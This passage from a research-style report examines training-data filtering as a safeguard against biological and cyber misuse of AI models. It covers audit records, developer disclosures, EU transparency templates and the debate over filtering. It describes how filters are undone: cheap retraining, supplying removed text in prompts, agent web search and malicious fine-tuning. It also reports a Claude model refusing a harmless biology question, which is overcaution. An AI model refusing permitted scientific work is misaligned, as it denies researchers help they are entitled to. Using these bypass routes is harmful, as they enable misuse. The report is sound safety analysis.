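Here Wᵢ₊₁ is the developer's next copy, W′ᵢ₊₁ is the auditor's version of it, and δ is a small allowance for differences between runs. If every segment passes, the listed text accounts for the finished weights. The auditor can then search the list for a subject instead of testing the model.

The auditor must also check the starting weights, since a developer could train on a private dataset before starting the record. Checking every segment costs as much as the original training. Checking a sample is cheaper, but if a developer hid text in one of 100 segments, checking ten at random would find it only 10% of the time. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, repeating a tenth of the training would cost about $275,000.

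Secrecy is another obstacle. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that data centres log snapshots of the weights, so that an inspector can demand a transcript that reproduces each one. According to the paper, however, developers are likely to be unwilling to hand over their data and weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. The developer commits to the data before training, which makes it harder to falsify the record later. The proposal covers fine-tuning, which uses far less computation than pretraining.

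### What developers disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they removed it or how they evaluated the result.

More recent documents are not much more specific. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes its filtering methods as "including deduplication and classification". Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives the part on training his own heading, "The Usual Model Training Summary". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists "safety filtering" among its methods, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to an earlier card for details of data processing. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment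 to the composition of its pretraining data.

Moonshot has disclosed more about results, releasing hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without filtering, a comparison outsiders can't make on their own.

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to give the amount of each kind of data within broad ranges, list their main sources and describe how they removed illegal content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

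The template reveals little about safety filters. Most virology is legal, so removing it doesn't count as removing illegal content, and the Commission deliberately lets developers keep secret exactly how they select data. The size ranges are also too wide to show a filter's effect. The top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a developer with 20 trillion could remove a third of its text without changing its answer. The EU's AI Office may check whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data.

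OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It does not include the subjects filtered, the amount removed or any test of the result. OpenAI could have added these details in the template's optional box for other information about data processing, but entered "N/A". The summary also states that OpenAI trained the model on text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so the effects of data choices made for those models may have carried over.

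The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack a required summary. Moonshot's models are on neither list. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C.

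AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most of the developers that said they used Common Crawl did not state which snapshots. Without that information, an outsider cannot even reconstruct the collection the developer started from. The open Swiss model Apertus did much better, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

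## What a filtering record can prove about a deployed model

Suppose a developer publishes a complete and honest record of its filter, including the code, the threshold and a list of every document removed. The record proves that training did not use those documents. A safety argument needs the stronger conclusion that because the model was trained without the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous, for example, it cannot help anyone do so.

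A structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable is called a safety case. O'Brien and colleagues present their work as progress towards safety cases for closed models that rest on inability, meaning that the model cannot do the harm even if someone gets past its other safeguards. Such a case needs five premises:

1. The filter caught X at every stage of training.
2. The model cannot work out X from the text that remained.
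3. Nobody will give the model X while using it.
4. Nobody will retrain the model on X.
5. The developer identified X correctly before training.

The record bears directly on only the first. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities that each premise is false, then

P(the model cannot help with X) ≥ 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)

If each premise has a 5% chance of being false, the probability that the model cannot help is at least 75%. The true figure may be higher, because the model may be unable to help even if a premise is false. But if any premise is almost certainly false, the minimum falls to zero and the argument gives no assurance.

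### What the filter caught and what the model can infer

The Deep Ignorance blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in its test set, but that figure is weak evidence of how well it works on ordinary web pages. About 90% of the hazardous test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of papers. The rest were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Nobody knows how many hazardous pages it missed on the web as a whole.

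The record must also cover midtraining and post-training, including answers written by other models, whose training data the developer may never have seen. Even a complete record doesn't show what the model can infer from the data that was kept. It is hard for a model to reconstruct a missing laboratory fact, but Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks.

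Testing the finished model checks both premises at once. If the model answers no better than chance without seeing the options, it probably neither read the answers nor worked them out. Such a test is better evidence than the filtering record, but it covers only the questions the evaluators asked. O'Brien and colleagues point out that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get out of a model.

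### Text supplied at the time of use

Filtering training data doesn't limit what people can put in a prompt. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy after reading it. In the "closed-book" version, the models being tested saw only the question and its options. In the "open-book" version, they also saw the abstract, and the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

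Circuit breaking helped because it also disrupts how the model processes text in the prompt. But no defence withstood retraining followed by a prompt that contained the abstract. A developer who tests one attack at a time may therefore overestimate how safe a model is.

The open-book test was also easier than a real task. The researchers picked the right abstract for every question and asked for questions that the abstract would make easy. Someone planning an attack would have to find the relevant papers, judge which to trust, and fill in what they leave out. A model with no background in virology might do that badly. The result shows that a filtered model can use a fact it is given, but not that it can turn a collection of papers into a workable plan.

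Agents can find some information themselves with tools such as web search. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a harmless example. The blog's author and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models how saponin, a compound that disrupts cell membranes, helps researchers remove human cells from clinical samples. The models could search for papers and open them. An open-weight DeepSeek model wrote its report in under four minutes for five cents, and Quick gave it 85%. This was only one question, and the model may have already known the subject, but an agent can evidently do a literature search quickly and cheaply.

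O'Brien and colleagues had a reply to this problem in 2025. If a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person can use the tool without the model, so the model adds little. On this view, what matters is the uplift the model provides:

uplift = chance of success with the model and the search tool − chance of success with the search tool alone

The reply works well for a single fact. If a person needs two minutes to find the name of a mutation, a model that finds it saves only two minutes. The reply is weaker when finding the text is a small part of the job. An agent may also compare a hundred papers, adapt a method to the available equipment and suggest why an experiment failed. These tasks depend on general abilities the filter was designed to preserve.

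O'Brien no longer finds the reply convincing, and wrote in autumn 2026 that it had relied too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. O'Brien gave programming as a comparison. O'Brien already knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from agents that run experiments around the clock.

The same weakness may affect specialised models. Some protein models look up related sequences when they make a prediction. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that filtering may work less well on these models because a user could supply the missing viral proteins, but they did not test any.

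### Whether anyone will retrain the model

In the recovery tests, retraining a filtered model usually cost less than $200 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the 300 million tokens of training their models withstood are few in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of further training can almost certainly run several thousand more.

O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and from this they infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect good training text. That estimate may be too low for unpublished information and too high for published science, since part of WMDP's cost went on test questions that an attacker would not need, and its biology papers came from PubMed, a public index.

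The premise would be stronger if the data were scarce. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or to the data for dangerous tasks. Their results give some support for controlling data, since their models needed proteins from a viral family to predict that family well. However, most of the protein sequences an attacker would want today are already public.

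Official descriptions of filtering have become more cautious. In the University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of the Deep Ignorance results, Stephen Casper of the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the paper's two lead authors, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), which the institute published in October 2026, calls filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The later study covered protein models rather than language models, which explains part of the change. Righetti and colleagues similarly hold that, for biological models in general, filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them outright.

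### Dangers that nobody foresaw

A developer can filter out only what it already considers dangerous. Suppose it removes everything about ten families of viruses, and a year later researchers discover that an eleventh family can spread easily between people. The model still contains whatever it learned about the eleventh. In the protein experiments, removing some viral families left predictions for the others mostly intact, which suggests that the filter would do little to reduce what the model knows about the eleventh.

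It is also unknown how much knowledge a filter must remove to be effective. Maiwald and colleagues measured how much filtering worsened a model's predictions, but no benchmark yet shows how much such a change affects the risk of a biological attack. A developer can therefore choose the right subject and filter it well without knowing whether the model retains enough knowledge to matter.

### Anthropic's objection and O'Brien's reply

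Chen and colleagues' results at Anthropic were encouraging, but the company later decided not to rely on filtering to prevent misuse for chemical and biological weapons. An employee who works on safeguards said that removing only the text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Making a model truly unhelpful for weapons work would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and Anthropic was not sure that the reduction in risk would justify the loss to science.

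The two accounts are compatible. The published filter reduced dangerous knowledge by a third, which is much easier than making a model useless to an attacker. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check requests and answers, which it can update without retraining the model whenever someone finds a way around them.

The objection applies even to a perfect filter. An agent could still look up the missing text, so the company would have to monitor what the agent does or train it to decline. The filter would add no protection, whether or not those measures worked.

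Filtering can stop some dangerous requests that monitoring misses, because the two safeguards fail on different occasions. Suppose monitoring misses 20 out of 1,000 dangerous requests. If the filtered model lacks the knowledge to answer 15 of those 20, and the users don't supply it, five requests succeed instead of 20. Filtering also gives some protection if someone steals the weights, because the stolen model lacks the knowledge too. An Anthropic employee acknowledged that other safeguards rarely have this advantage.

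O'Brien, replying to Anthropic in a personal capacity, asked for more evidence before developers give up on filtering. Anthropic had not explained how carefully it chose the text to remove, which tests it used or whether it replaced the removed text with harmless writing on nearby subjects, which O'Brien considers important. In Deep Ignorance, the strong filter lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, from 44.9% to 43.2%. The weak filter, which replaced the text it removed in midtraining, left the score at 44.8%. The weak filter also removed less text, so replacement may not fully explain the smaller drop.

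O'Brien also questioned whether everyone needs the same model. If only a small group of scientists needs specialised virology, a company could give nearly all its users the filtered model and train a second copy on the removed text for scientists who register. That would avoid much of the harm to research that Anthropic described.

O'Brien's case is strongest for open-weight models. The claim that monitoring makes a filter unnecessary assumes that someone can monitor the model, but a developer cannot do that after releasing the weights. O'Brien has since become more worried about relying on filtering for these models too, writing in autumn 2026 that Deep Ignorance may have been too optimistic and that companies might be treating filtering as a complete solution. O'Brien wants developers to invest in methods that stop an open model from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about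 it when it appears in a prompt.

Neither side now thinks filtering is enough by itself. They still disagree about how much related science a developer must remove before the filter makes a real difference. The public experiments cannot settle this, because they used small models and mostly tested knowledge with exam-style questions. Anthropic has not published the later work behind its decision.

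### Closed and open models

Three of the premises depend heavily on how the developer releases the model.

| Premise | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody supplies the missing text | The company can monitor prompts and search results | Users choose their own documents and tools |
| Nobody retrains the model | The company must keep the weights secure and check any fine-tuning it offers | Anyone with a copy can retrain it |
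| The developer identified the danger in advance | The company can add safeguards or withdraw the model | Existing copies stay as they are |

OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 Astra a week after SecureBio reported that one version rarely refused to help users evade DNA screening. OpenAI could have made a similar correction after release, because it kept control of the weights.

A developer that finds such a fault in an open-weight model can publish a better version, but people can keep using the old one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall released weights, so a danger the developer recognises later remains in every existing copy.

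Governments could still make a dangerous model harder to use. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that most people download weights from a hosting platform or run them on rented cloud computers, and that an American ban could cover both. A ban would deter ordinary companies and users, but it would have much less effect on people who already have copies or on computers outside the United States, so the article also calls for international cooperation.

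*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open models help safety researchers and make the public more aware of AI, which could reduce the risks from much more powerful systems later. If so, developers who are considering withholding a model because its filter might fail should take into account the research this would prevent.

### What it costs to change a filter

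Training one Deep Ignorance model took about 15,600 H100 hours, and filtering the data took about 2,900 more. The table uses these figures to estimate the cost of different ways to correct a filtering mistake, at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

| Correction | Work needed | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove more text from every stage | Filter the data and train again from the beginning | 18,500 | $74,000 |
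| Remove more text from midtraining only | Repeat midtraining from a saved copy | 1,400 | $5,700 |
| Restore everything the strong filter removed from pretraining | Train the finished model once on that text | 1,200 | $4,800 |

The last row assumes that the removed documents were of average length, and the second row leaves out the cost of filtering the midtraining data again. Even so, making a filter stricter throughout training costs about 15 times as much as restoring removed text. This supports filtering too much rather than too little, if the developer is willing to restore text when users need it.

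Training costs grow with the number of weights and training tokens, reaching about $2.75 million for the largest Olmo 3 model. That figure includes post-training, which the developer would have to repeat after changing the base model. A company with a closed model would also need another safeguard while it retrained. Retraining an open-weight model would produce a safer new version but would not change the copies people already had.

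Removable weights can make some corrections easier. But if nobody foresaw a danger, the developer would not have separated the data related to it before training, and would still need to retrain the model or use a different safeguard.

### The loss to biology and security research

Researchers who make vaccines and track outbreaks are among those who most need specialised knowledge of viruses. Removing that knowledge from a model makes the model less useful to them, even if its average scores stay the same. Token filtering does less damage to neighbouring subjects, as Rathi and Radford found, but it still removes the filtered subject for everyone.

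The alternatives to filtering also hinder scientists. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question about saponin on biosecurity grounds, although the older Opus 5 and all the open-weight models answered it. The author reports that earlier Claude models refused basic questions about DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. A company can correct an over-sensitive classifier much faster than it can retrain a model, but until it does, scientists are no better off than they would be with a filtered model.

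A company could instead give trusted users the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology that only approved users can search. The model's ability to use supplied text, which weakens filtering in an open model, would be useful here. The company could also withdraw a user's access or correct the database without changing the weights. But the model would have to rely on the search results, and it might understand them poorly if it had never been trained on virology.

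For deeper knowledge, the company could train a separate copy on the removed text, as O'Brien proposed. It would then have to maintain two models and protect the unfiltered one from theft. With either approach, someone must decide who counts as a trusted user, and a student or a small laboratory may struggle to qualify.

Scientists can also restore the abilities that filtering removed from an open model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a laboratory that needs a protein model to work on viruses could retrain it on public sequences for less than $80 in computing. The loss to science is therefore small when the safeguard is weak, and a filter that was more expensive to undo would stop more laboratories as well as more attackers.

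Attacking and defending software take much of the same knowledge. A programmer may ask a model to exploit a reported flaw to find out whether it is real, and then to check that a repair works. A model that has lost the ability to attack software is less useful for this. Users of open models may also include defenders who cannot send private code to an outside company.

### Filtering in safety frameworks

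Official guidance generally treats filtering as one safeguard among several. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists training data filtering, monitoring and staged access as examples of safety measures. Under the Code, safety measures should also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and suit the way the developer releases the model. A filtering record alone would not show that either condition is met.

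Company frameworks usually depend on what a model can do, not on what its developer removed from the training data. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it mentioned filtering harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the company still applied its stricter protections because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons capable of mass harm.

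Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 95% of frontier language models, but in only 1.4% of the specialised biological models it examined. The language models relied heavily on checking requests and answers while the model is in use. The few specialised models with safeguards more often used filtered training data or post-training methods, whose effects stay in the weights when a developer releases them.

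The UK's AI Security Institute notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing weights openly. Its own findings suggest that filtering is not enough to justify this for protein models, because an attacker with the right sequences can undo the filter with few resources. There is no agreed test for when filtering is enough. *Beyond the Binary* compared the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

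When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it provided stronger evidence than a filtering record alone. It had filtered some text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the model's pretraining data, but it also tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the company used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on tasks related to creating threats, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as a coding agent on hacking competitions.

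The biology test therefore combined retraining with supplied text, which together defeated every defence in Deep Ignorance. After this training, gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" risk level for biology in the company's safety framework. This result is more direct evidence about misuse than a list of removed documents, but it does not separate the filter's effect from the limits of the model's general ability.

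The result also depends on the training methods and search tools that OpenAI had in 2025. An attacker can now apply better ones to the same weights. OpenAI could repeat the test with current methods, but if gpt-oss then exceeded the limit, the company could not recall the copies already in use.
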